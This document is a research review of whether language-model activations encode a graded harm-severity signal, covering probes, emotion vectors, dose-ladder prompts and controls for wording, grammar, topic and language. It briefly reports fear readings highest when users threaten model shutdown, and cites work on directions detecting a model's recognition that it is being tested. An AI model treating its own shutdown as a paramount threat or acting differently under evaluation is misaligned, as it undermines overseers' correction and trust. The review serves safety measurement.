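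Neurons can detect harmful text without labelled training data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

Neurons have two of the same difficulties as autoencoder features. Cammarata reports that a neuron for the Titanic is weakly active on sea voyages in general and on steam engines of the period, so its activation strength also seems to reflect how close a text is to the main concept. Neurons also become more specific as networks grow. In a small vision network, one neuron may cover many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for particular cars. A larger network might likewise have separate neurons for particular dangers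 instead of one for danger in general.

### What a severity feature would have to do

None of these studies grades harm by severity. Most sort texts by topic or by whether they are harmful, and where they examine activation strength, it mostly follows recognition or closeness to a typical example. These tests can't show that a feature represents severity.

If a feature represents harm severity on a common scale, its activation should rise with severity within unrelated topics and be similar for similarly severe harms. Rewording or translating a request should barely change the activation. The feature should also distinguish the severity of a request from the gravity of its subject, so a history student's question about the Black Death should activate it less than a plan to spread plague.

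Researchers would need to choose the feature on one set of ladders and test it on others, because a large dictionary offers many chances for a lucky match. If activations were random, a feature's activations would rank five rungs in the right order once in 120 tries. Among 20,480 features, about 170 would pass on one ladder by luck, and one or two would pass on two. With three ladders, the chance that any feature passed them all would be about 1%. In the largest Claude dictionary, which has roughly 12 million features in use, about seven would pass all three. Most features would be inactive on any one ladder, which lowers these numbers, but ladders with similar wording would raise them.

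Steering could then test whether the model uses the feature's activation as a measure of how severe a harm is. If so, raising the activation in small steps on a fraud request should make the model rate the fraud as progressively worse, without making it write about weapons or disease.

If no single feature passes, a combination of features still might. Researchers could fit a weighted sum of features to severity ratings for some topics and test it on the others. This would be an ordinary probe with features as its inputs, and its weights would show whether it relied on signs of severity, such as death or the number of victims, or on something like academic formatting.

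## Testing whether the signal rises with severity

A researcher can test for a graded signal by calculating the rank correlation between the rungs of a severity ladder and the harm reading for each rung. The result depends heavily on which requests are included.

### Leaving out the harmless requests

In this invented example, two harm directions, A and B, each give readings for three harmless requests and five harmful ones:

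| Request | Reading on A | Reading on B |
|---|---|---|
| Three harmless requests | −2.0, −1.8, −1.9 | All below 0 |
| Harmful, severity 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Harmful, severity 2 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Harmful, severity 3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Harmful, severity 4 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Harmful, severity 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Both directions score every harmful request above every harmless one, so both have an AUROC of 1.0, but only direction B ranks the harmful requests by severity.

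When no items tie, Spearman's rank correlation is

*r* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of items, and *d* is the difference between an item's rank by severity and its rank by reading. On A, the harmful requests have reading ranks of 2, 5, 1, 4 and 3, from least to most severe. These differ from the severity ranks by 1, 3, 2, 0 and 2, and the squared differences add up to 18. The correlation is therefore 1 − 108/120, or 0.10. On B, all the differences are zero, so the correlation is 1.0.

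If the researcher includes the three harmless requests, A's correlation rises to about 0.76. (The harmless requests tie for lowest severity, so this is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.) Almost all of it comes from the gap between harmless and harmful requests. Shuffling A's five harmful readings at random would give 0.73 on average, and even reversing the correct order would give 0.49. B's correlation over all eight requests is 0.98, so pooling makes a useless severity signal look only somewhat worse than a perfect one. A correlation of 0.7 between harm readings and severity in a mixed dataset may therefore come from a signal that only separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

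### The shape of the rise

A high rank correlation among the harmful requests still doesn't establish a graded signal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* explains that the measure captures any relationship that keeps rising, straight or curved. It can also be high for a signal with only two levels. Suppose a detector for lethal harm is off for the two mildest harmful rungs and on for the three most severe. If random noise decides the order within each group, the rank correlation will average 0.75.

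Plotting the readings against the severity levels helps distinguish a step from saturation. A step stays level, jumps once and stays level again. A signal that saturates rises at first and then flattens, so it might separate theft from assault but not assault from a massacre. For safety, saturation is the more worrying failure because the signal can't separate the worst requests from each other.

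Severity levels give only an order, so a straight line doesn't show that the signal rises in proportion to severity. Spacing the levels unevenly would turn the line into a curve without changing the evidence. A flat stretch is easier to interpret. If raters agree that one level is worse than another but the readings are the same, the signal doesn't distinguish between them.

Averaging readings across many ladders can hide sudden jumps. If five ladders have six rungs each, and the reading on each ladder jumps once from 0 to 5, at a different rung, the averages from the lowest rung to the highest are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. These averages form a straight line, though none of the ladders rises steadily. Researchers should therefore look at individual ladders before averaging them.

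### How many ladders are enough

A single ladder is weak evidence, because random readings on five harmful rungs produce a rank correlation of at least 0.9 about 4% of the time.

Repeating the test on many ladders makes it much more powerful. Random readings on five rungs give correlations that average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over 20 independent ladders has a standard deviation of only about 0.11, so an average of 0.3 would be hard to attribute to chance. However, 20 rewordings of the same poisoning ladder aren't independent, so the number of unrelated topics matters more than the number of sentences.

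*AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a collection of short scenes for studying emotion in language models, predicts that a model's internal signal should grow with emotional intensity if the model detects an amount of emotion, but stay about level within each emotion if it only sorts scenes into categories. The collection includes peak and moderate scenes, whose intensities a clinical psychologist set by judgement, but it leaves the test to others. In a peak scene about rage, someone discovers a betrayal with immediate, irreversible consequences. Moderate scenes may be more ambiguous, more distant in time or less severe, so a weaker signal could reflect any of these differences. Two levels are also too few to show whether the signal rises steadily with intensity.

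### A dose ladder in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known test of this kind concerns emotion rather than harmful requests. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model from Anthropic, where they work. They had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, or 205,200 stories in all. They checked the stories by reading ten for each of 30 emotions.

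They then ran the stories through the model and recorded its residual stream. For each story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If *μ*_e is the average over all the stories for emotion *e*, the emotion vector is

*v*_e = *μ*_e − (average of *μ* over all 171 emotions)

Some of these vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers found the main directions that together explained half the variance in emotionally neutral conversations and removed them from every vector. They took most readings about two-thirds of the way through the model.

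Anthropic researchers wrote prompts that differ only in a number to check that their emotion vectors respond to meaning rather than vocabulary. In one prompt, "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", X ranged from a safe dose to a dangerous one. They read the activations at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that the "afraid" vector becomes increasingly active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rises to life-threatening levels.

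The Tylenol prompt was one of six numerical templates. Another varied the number of hours without food or drink. For each template, Sofroniew and colleagues plotted the afraid, happy, sad and calm vectors. They present these plots as evidence that the vectors track what a prompt means. They give no rank correlations for them and don't propose the vectors as a measure of severity.

A rise in "afraid" at the colon before the reply could partly reflect a worried answer that the model is about to give, because activations at that point largely predict the reply. Across eight other prompts, emotion readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

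A second Tylenol experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The user cheerfully reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. At the digit that differs, early layers showed no clear difference between the two prompts. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 mg, even within the user's message. The difference was largest at the colon. Because the user expresses only happiness, Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this activity as the model's assessment of the situation.

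These results are good evidence that a signal inside Claude changes with danger even when the wording barely changes. But a higher dose makes liver damage both more likely and more severe. A thousand milligrams is an ordinary dose, while 8,000 is about twice the usual daily limit for adults. To separate likelihood from severity, a test could keep the outcome equally certain in every prompt, for example by having a doctor confirm mild, serious or fatal liver damage.

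### Replications on open models

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the first part of the study, including the numerical templates, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Hong used the same number of stories and read layer 21 of 32. For each of the 24 combinations of template and emotion, Hong calculated the rank correlation between the number in the template and the emotion reading. The correlation had the expected sign in 19 cases, and its absolute value exceeded 0.7 in 20. The "afraid" reading rose with the Tylenol dose and with hours without food or drink (Hong's accompanying post, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, also mentions the latter).

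Only 19 of the 24 correlations had the right sign, so at least one of the 20 strong ones had the wrong sign. If the signs were independent coin flips, 19 or more would be right about three times in a thousand. But they aren't independent, since calm tends to fall when fear rises, so the six templates are a fairer measure of the amount of evidence. The 20 strong correlations are also less informative than they look, because a signal that only followed the size of the number would correlate strongly in every template.

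The readings that Hong calls cosine similarities run from about −1.5 to 2.0, but a cosine must lie between −1 and 1. They are probably projections that Hong didn't divide by the length of the activation vector. That would explain why they are so much larger than Claude's, and it wouldn't necessarily change their order within a template.

Two other replications tested how the emotion vectors are arranged, but not the dose ladders. In Claude, the main axis of variation separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions (valence), and the next separates intense from mild ones (arousal). These axes correlated with human ratings of emotion words at 0.81 and 0.66. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the same procedure on Gemma 2 27B before chat training and found correlations of 0.72 and 0.67. But the arousal result held only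 with the full set of 171 emotions and in late layers, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. *Gemotions*, a replication on the chat model Gemma4-31B, found a strong valence axis at every layer tested, but its second axis separated hostile from peaceful dispositions rather than intense from mild emotions. Models seem to represent whether an emotion is good or bad more consistently than how intense it is, which is a reason to be cautious about reading degrees from these vectors.

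Hollowell also tried to match 12 everyday scenarios to the emotions they imply. The intended emotion had the highest raw reading in none of them, compared with 9 of 12 in Hong's Llama. Hollowell took these readings at the end of the user's message, where the signal had been weaker in Claude too. Some vectors also had high readings on every scenario and others low ones. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average, the intended emotion was among the top 15 in all 12 scenarios, but Hollowell chose this correction after the first test failed and treats the result only as a clue. Constant differences between vectors would matter much less on a severity ladder, where a researcher compares readings from a single vector.

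### How models represent the numbers themselves

Dose ladders work only if the model represents how large the numbers are. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested this in seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained linear regressions on the activations at each number's last token to predict the number's base-2 logarithm. In Mistral-7B, the predictions had a median error of about 2.3% on simple made-up prompts and 19% on scientific papers.

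Yuchi and colleagues asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². They also trained a linear classifier to predict the answer from the models' activations at the end of the question. The classifier was much more accurate than the models' stated answers.

| Model | Correct when asked | Correct from activations |
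|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always named the second number. GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model whose activations aren't public, answered 94% correctly. The difficulty came from mixing notations, since the models made no mistakes when both numbers used the same notation. A small model could therefore state the wrong order for "8 × 10³ mg" and "500 mg" even if its activations contain the right one.

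The dose should double at each rung of a dose ladder, because equal increases in dose are not equal steps on a logarithmic scale. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 mg is a full step on the base-2 scale, but going from 7,000 to 8,000 mg is only 0.19 of a step. On an evenly spaced ladder, a reading that only followed the logarithm of the number would rise quickly and then flatten, as it would for sums of money. A researcher might mistake this flattening for saturation in represented severity.

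Doubling the dose can also help distinguish severity from number size. A signal that tracks the logarithm of the number should rise equally from 500 to 1,000 mg and from 4,000 to 8,000 mg. A severity signal should hardly change over the first doubling, because both doses are ordinary, but rise clearly over the second. Hong's rank correlations can't separate these patterns, because neither signal falls as the dose increases.

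Yuchi and colleagues studied numbers without units or context, but the danger of a quantity depends on both. Eight thousand milligrams of sugar, for example, is a harmless two teaspoons or so. A model has to combine the number with the unit and the substance before it can represent any danger, and the late appearance of the "terrified" signal in Claude suggests that this takes many layers. Changing "8,000 mg" to "8 g" would help check whether the signal tracks the danger or the numeral, since the danger stays the same while the numeral becomes a thousand times smaller.

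### Emotion vectors and unsafe activities

Sofroniew and colleagues also related the vectors to Claude's preferences among activities, some of them harmful. They wrote 64 activities in eight categories, including Helpful, Neutral, Misaligned and Unsafe, and asked Claude to choose between the activities in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders. From these choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, which rises when Claude chooses the activity and rises more when the alternative has a high score. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

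Next they asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and recorded the activation of the emotion vectors while the model read the description. Activation correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71 for the "blissful" vector and −0.74 for the "hostile" vector.

The researchers used steering to test whether the vectors influence the choices. They added one emotion vector at a time to the activations for half of the activities, scaled to half the typical length of the residual stream vector, and left the other half unchanged. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Under the standard Elo formula, an activity that had been winning half its comparisons would win about 77% of them with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, the size of a vector's steering effect closely followed its original correlation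 with preference (*r* = 0.85).

In Llama, Hong found similar correlations between activations and preferences (0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile"), but steering had tiny effects in the opposite direction. Steering with "content" lowered the steered activities' scores by 4.6 points, which would turn a 50% chance of winning into 49.3%. Hong attributes this to positive emotions making Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly, which pulled down the average. That could be right, but the average changed so little that the result is weak evidence about how Llama weighs harm.

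Even in Claude, these correlations don't show that the vectors track severity, because they pool pleasant and repugnant activities, much as the invented example pooled harmless and harmful requests. A vector that only separated the Helpful activities from the Unsafe ones would still produce a strong correlation, without ranking the unsafe activities at all. A low preference also doesn't have to mean severe harm. In Hong's replication, activities in the Aversive category had an average Elo of 707, slightly below the 726 for Unsafe ones. To test whether the vectors track severity, researchers would have to compare them with severity ratings within the Unsafe category, and its eight activities are few for that comparison.

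### Is fear for a user the same as severity of misuse?

The Tylenol prompts involve a user in danger but no wrongdoing, so they don't show whether the "afraid" vector would also rise with the severity of a harmful request. There are reasons to doubt that it would.

In Anthropic's own example of a harmful request, a user asked for help increasing engagement among young, low-income users with "high-spending behavior", and the "angry" vector was active throughout the model's reasoning. This is only one example, but it fits how people tend to fear for someone who has taken an overdose and to be angry at someone who exploits others. If a model follows the same pattern, its fear reading for a fraud request could be low even if the fraud would have many victims.

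Fear readings also respond to threats other than harm to people. Tagliabue and colleagues built a fear direction in each of 25 open models and applied it to 420 short conversations. They standardised the readings within each model, so that 0 is the average conversation and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Conversations in which the user was in pain, grieving or abused averaged +0.38, those in which the user mistreated the model averaged +0.16, and those in which the user threatened to shut the model down averaged +0.70. Ranking conversations by fear would therefore put some shutdown threats above serious human suffering, which a severity scale should not do.

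In Hong's replication, the "hostile" vector read positive for unsafe and misaligned activities and negative for helpful ones. That might make it a better candidate for misuse, but hostility concerns the attitude behind an act more than its consequences, and someone can politely ask for help contaminating a reservoir.

Prompts that vary the dose of a drug could test these possibilities. In one version the user has taken X mg of Tylenol, in another the user's child has swallowed it by accident, and in a third the user plans to slip it into a flatmate's drink. A common severity signal should rise with X in all three, after adjusting for the child's smaller body. If a fear signal rises in the first two versions and an anger signal rises in the third, the model may have several emotional responses that each grow with danger, rather than a single severity scale.

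### Fitting severity levels directly

Researchers can also train a probe directly on severity levels, instead of relying on a direction for harm or fear to be graded. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) used this approach for the strength of the evidence behind medical claims, with four ordered levels. As in the number experiments, the activations contained information that the models' stated grades didn't convey.

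The study used two methods that would also work for severity. One is ridge regression, which predicts the level as a weighted sum of activations while penalising large weights, and so produces a single direction. The other estimates the probability *p*_k of each level *k* and combines them into an expected score:

*score* = 1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + 3 × *p*₃ + 4 × *p*₄

A mid-range expected score, like an average of human ratings, can mean either moderate harm or uncertainty between the extremes. Reporting the four probabilities along with the score distinguishes these cases.

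The closest example for harm itself is *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which trained guard models (separate models that screen content for safety) on five ordered safety levels. On held-out examples, the scores of its 8-billion-parameter guard formed five peaks in the right order, and they overlapped mostly between neighbouring levels. Five annotators also compared 600 pairs of examples. They agreed with the guard's order much more often when its two scores were far apart, so a small difference in score is weak evidence that one example is more severe than the other.

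So a single number can order safety levels fairly well, including the middle ones. But the guard learned that order from its training labels, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary chat model computes severity while it reads a request. A weaker form of this objection applies to a severity probe on a chat model's activations, because the probe could learn from its labels which topics are usually severe.

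Testing the probe on new topics would guard against this. Researchers could also train it only on the mildest and gravest harmful requests and then test it on the levels in between. The training data would contain no information about how to order the middle levels, so if the probe ordered them correctly within each new topic, the order would have to come from the model's activations.

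## Ruling out wording, grammar and topic

A harm reading can rise across a series of increasingly severe requests without measuring severity. Suppose the requests ask how to annoy, bruise, maim and massacre a group of people. The verbs become more alarming as the harm gets worse, and "maim" is much rarer than "annoy", so a signal for alarming or rare words could rise too. In a benchmark, the most severe requests might be blunt commands while the milder ones are questions, or requests of different severity might be in different languages. Ruling out each of these explanations requires a control that changes the property in question while keeping severity the same.

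### Alarming words

XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, uses the same alarming words in both groups. "How can I kill a Python process?" is harmless, while "How can I kill a person?" is not. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on standard collections of harmful and harmless prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless prompts as harmful. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was also over 95% accurate on most of the original collections, so the probes' high accuracy on them was weak evidence that the probes had learned anything about harm.

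When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right 96.5–100% of the time on four standard collections. But a probe can learn easier cues instead of harm if those cues separate its training examples equally well.

A July 2026 test separated harm from alarming wording more directly. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, compared four groups of 120 prompts on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a list of trigger words fixed in advance:

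| Prompts | Average harm score (0 to 1) | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with trigger words | 0.983 | 100% |
| Harmful, without trigger words | 0.982 | 100% |
| Harmless but alarming | 0.225 | 59% |
| Harmless and ordinary | 0.035 | 8% |

Among the harmful prompts, the harm score barely depended on trigger words. It also stayed fairly low for harmless prompts that the model often refused. Refusal therefore seems more sensitive to alarming wording than the harm score is.

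Both harmful groups came from AdvBench, so a shared style could keep both scores high. The scores are also near their maximum, where a logistic probe compresses differences. Kwon selected prompts without trigger words instead of editing the words out, so the two harmful groups may differ in other ways. The harmless groups came from different collections, XSTest and Alpaca, so the gap between them may partly reflect style.

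Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of harmful prompts with trigger words, 59% of those without, and 12% of harmless but alarming prompts. With 120 prompts in each group, the difference between the first two figures could easily be chance.

A probe also needs to be compared with a classifier that uses only the text. Tsatsos (2026) made this comparison in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, which studies whether a probe still works after further training changes the model. In four model families, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17–35 degrees, but the original probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by less than 0.03.

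Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. The probes had an AUROC of 0.88–0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, a separate collection of prompts for studying over-refusal, where the probes scored 0.67–0.84 and the text-only classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59–81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, but also 29–42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Some of the apparent false alarms could be errors in OR-Bench's labels, which come from the benchmark's own moderation process.

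The thresholds did not carry over between datasets either. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because the OR-Bench prompts had lower scores. Researchers who take mild requests from one dataset and grave requests from another could therefore find that scores rise with severity, or miss such a rise, just because typical scores differ between the datasets.

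To separate severity from wording, a severity ladder can describe a grave outcome in plain words, such as "make sure nobody in the building wakes up", and something trivial in alarming words, such as "murder a song at karaoke". *AIPsy-Affect* also controls for vivid writing with 48 detailed scenes that have no human stakes, such as a lathe machining brass, matched to the emotional scenes in length and sentence complexity. A severity signal that is high on scenes like these may reflect the prose style.

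### Commands, questions and statements

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their probes had learned the form of a request. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of the new prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased a sample of these prompts without changing their meaning, accuracy rose to 83–100%.

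This is strong evidence that phrasing affected how the probes classified requests, but the classifications are binary. The bread request may have scored well below the bomb request and still exceeded the threshold for harmful. A claim about severity depends more on the size of that difference than on the classification.

An informal experiment from 2026 compared the effects of grammar and content in nine models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters. The experimenter wrote 20 sets of four prompts, and each set combined harmful and neutral content with imperative and declarative forms. For example, one set contained commands to write a tutorial on making a bomb or a candle, and statements that bombs or candles can be made from household materials. The experimenter projected all 80 prompts onto a direction in each model and used an analysis of variance to separate the two effects.

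The measure of each effect was partial eta squared:

*η*²ₚ = *SS*_effect / (*SS*_effect + *SS*_error)

*SS* is a sum of squares, a measure of variation. *SS*_effect is the variation that comes from differences between the averages, for example between commands and statements. *SS*_error is the variation that neither factor nor their combination explains. The result runs from 0 to 1, and its average over the models was 0.638 for grammar and 0.083 for content. Grammar had a statistically significant effect in all nine models, and content in five.

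Each value is a share of a different total, so the values needn't add up to 1. If the unexplained variation were 100 units, grammar's value of 0.638 would mean about 176 units of variation, and content's value of 0.083 would mean about 9. Grammar would then account for nearly 20 times as much variation as content, although 0.638 is only about 8 times 0.083.

The result counts against this particular direction, which was not built to measure harm. The direction came from 15 pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", not from harmful and harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues had already found that harmfulness and refusal have different directions, so a direction built from refusal phrases could easily miss harm.

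The experimenter also averaged the activations over all the tokens in each prompt. This probably favours grammar, because changing "bomb" to "candle" directly alters one word of a command, while turning the command into a statement alters most of the sentence. A statement that bombs can be made at home also doesn't ask for anything, so a signal for harmful requests should be lower for the statement than for the command. This analysis would count that difference as an effect of grammar.

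In a second attempt, the experimenter built a direction from the differences between the harmful and harmless commands. Grammar still dominated content (0.613 against 0.006), which the experimenter took as a sign that harm may not lie along a single direction. But the experimenter used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the 20 differences vary most. This method normally subtracts the average difference first, which removes what the harmful prompts have in common. The remainder mostly reflects how the bomb–candle difference departs from, say, the ransomware–screensaver difference. The mean-difference direction would have been a fairer test. These results show the limits of the two directions tested, but they don't show that harm is absent from the activations.

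The experiment is still a useful warning that many models can give similar readings because they respond to phrasing in the same way. All nine models ranked 100 prompts from a harm benchmark in much the same order along the first direction, even though that direction responded mainly to grammar.

To control for grammar, researchers can take a set of prompts that share one sentence and differ only in the severity of the harm, and write each prompt as a command, a question and a first-person plan with a request for help. The reading should rise with severity in all three versions and differ little between versions at the same severity. Bare statements are less suitable because they also change whether the user is asking for help.

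### Topic

Harmful prompts often involve malware, explosives or poisons, but people also ask about these for legitimate reasons. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) assembled 450 pairs of requests with the same topic and similar phrasing. One request in each pair asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help adapting a malicious program for an attack, and the other for help analysing it in an authorised investigation.

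Schwarz used AdvBench and Alpaca to build harm directions in five models, closely following Llorente-Saguer's method. On a broad set of harmful and harmless prompts, the directions had an AUROC of 0.996–0.999. On the main set of 70 matched pairs, it fell to 0.70–0.86, but the harmful request still had the higher reading in 83–93% of pairs.

Both results are possible if a reading depends strongly on topic and less strongly on harm. Suppose a harmful malware request has a reading of 8 and its harmless partner 7, while a harmful fraud request has a reading of 5 and its partner 4. The harmful request has the higher reading in each pair, but the harmless malware request has a higher reading than the harmful fraud request, so no single threshold can separate harmful from harmless requests. In Schwarz's experiment, thresholds chosen on the original data flagged 94–100% of the harmful requests in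 the matched pairs and 69–99% of the harmless ones.

The high share of correctly ordered pairs is encouraging for a severity claim because it suggests that the reading can change with the requested action when the topic stays fixed. But the overlap between pairs is another reason to keep each severity ladder to one topic.

The AUROC of text-only classifiers fell from about 0.98 on the broad prompts to 0.54–0.57 on the matched pairs, so the activations carried over better than word counts did. However, when Schwarz trained new classifiers on the matched pairs, text-only ones reached 0.95 on held-out pairs, close to the 0.98–0.995 of activation-based ones. Language models had drafted the pairs, and the harmful versions evidently still shared some wording. A text-only comparison is therefore necessary even after careful matching.

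Technical vocabulary needs a separate check. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tests harm probes on harmless scientific questions that share many words with hazardous requests, including 895 chemistry queries from chatbot users and 546 questions from a difficult science exam. If a reading rises on a chemical weapons ladder because the most severe rungs mention more reagents, it should also be high on ordinary chemistry questions that mention those reagents.

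### Rare vocabulary

Descriptions of severe harms often use rare words. "Sarin", for example, is rarer than "bleach". *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) reports that changing a rare token shifts a sentence's representation further than changing a common one, and attributes this partly to common words having closer substitutes. A rare word might therefore change a harm reading a lot even if the model isn't representing danger.

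Rare words also tend to split into more tokens, which can affect readings that depend on length. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) studies grammar, but its control for this is useful here. Its sentences with rare words had about as many words as those with common ones, but more tokens. When it compared only sentences whose token counts differed by at most one, the models still did worse on the rare words, so extra tokens could not explain the whole difference. But this matching discarded many sentences and left a different subset for each model.

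A severity ladder should include rare words at the mild end too. The word "bisacodyl" is much rarer than "bleach", but bisacodyl is a laxative and would do less harm in someone's soup. If the reading for bisacodyl is higher, either the signal tracks word rarity or the model doesn't know what the drug does. Asking the model what the drug does can help distinguish these explanations.

### The language of the prompt

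Translating a request should not change its severity, but it can change its measured score. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that harmful and harmless prompts remain separable in languages with little training data, although their scores can weaken or shift. On this account, models often represent harm in those languages but fail to refuse.

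Balani and Panda (2026) argue in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that such evidence depends on which harmless prompts researchers use. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages. The easy test used prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, while the hard test took both its harmful and harmless prompts from XSTest. The table shows some results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a translation quality score, which compares the English originals with versions translated into each language and back.

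| Language | Translation score | AUROC, easy test | AUROC, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 72.8 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Arabic | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Vietnamese | 67.6 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Telugu | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In Amharic, the probe was nearly perfect on the easy test and close to chance on the hard one. From the easy test to the hard one, the probe's average score fell by 0.017 for the three languages with the most training data and by 0.276 for the three with the least. Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, showed the same pattern, with average drops of 0.008 and 0.251.

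Poor translation may explain part of the result for Amharic, but probably not for Telugu, which had about the same translation score as Arabic and Vietnamese. Another possible cause is that the models split words in some languages into many more tokens. Qwen used about 8 tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original. But the drop was far smaller in Hindi than in Amharic, even though Qwen used slightly more tokens in Hindi. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of token counts from that of scarce training data.

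The test has two limitations. The harmful prompts changed along with the harmless ones, so the harder harmless prompts may not account for the whole drop. The probes were also tested on translations of the prompts they were trained on. A high score in French may therefore mean only that the model represents a translated prompt much like its original, which is easier than recognising a new harmful request. This makes the failures in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic more worrying, because the probes had been trained on every request in English.

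Each ladder should therefore be in one language. Researchers can then translate the whole ladder and ask speakers of the target language to check that the severity is unchanged. If the translated readings still rise but are lower at every rung, the signal may preserve the order within each language but not be comparable between languages.

### The prompts that define the direction

These controls all concern the requests being tested, but the prompts used to build a direction also matter. Pooling alone can have a large effect. Llorente-Saguer found that two pooling methods produced harm directions 73 degrees apart. In August 2026, Noël's *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* showed how much a direction can depend on the prompt's wording when the method stays the same.

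Noël studied directions meant to detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Six framings presented a task as a test and six presented it as ordinary use, which gave 36 combinations around identical task text. Directions built from the same framings but different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different framings, the similarity fell to 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

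The choice of framing could reverse a conclusion about model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and how well the direction worked ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the framing. Only 0.8% of the variation in the scores came from consistent differences between the models. Adding more tasks would hardly have helped, because the framings ranked the models differently. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison would need about nine framings, even if the models differ as much as published results suggest.

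Harm may be less sensitive to framing than test recognition, which is a vaguer concept, and Noël didn't build harm directions from the 36 framings. But the same risk applies to any claim that one model has a steeper severity scale than another. If the comparison uses a single set of harmful and harmless prompts, the choice of set could determine which model's scale appears steeper.

Noël also tested directions that carried no information about the concept. To build them, he randomly swapped the two sides of each training pair and left the rest of the method unchanged. These directions still reached 70–116% of the published scores, partly because the method picks the best of many layers. A severity study that picks the layer with the highest rank correlation needs the same comparison, with the layer for the control directions chosen the same way.

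### Controls for a severity claim

- **Words:** Include grave requests in plain language and trivial ones with alarming words. Repeat the ladder with rare words at the mild end, and match token counts.
- **Grammar:** Keep one sentence form throughout each ladder, then repeat the ladder in other forms.
- **Topic:** Test mild and grave requests within each topic, alongside legitimate requests about the same subject.
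- **Language:** Translate whole ladders and have speakers check the severity of each rung.
- **Text-only baseline:** Train a word-count model on the same severity labels. The activations should predict severity better on new topics and prompts from other sources.
- **Direction:** Build it from several unrelated sets of prompts, and compare the results with directions built from shuffled labels.

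## Comparing the signal with human severity ratings

Researchers can compare a model's severity scale with people's in two ways. They can ask the model to rate each harm, or they can read a number from its activations while it processes a description of the harm. The two measurements can disagree. In Yuchi and colleagues' number experiments, small models often gave the wrong answer even when their activations contained the right one. A model can also learn to state the ratings people expect without representing the harms any differently.

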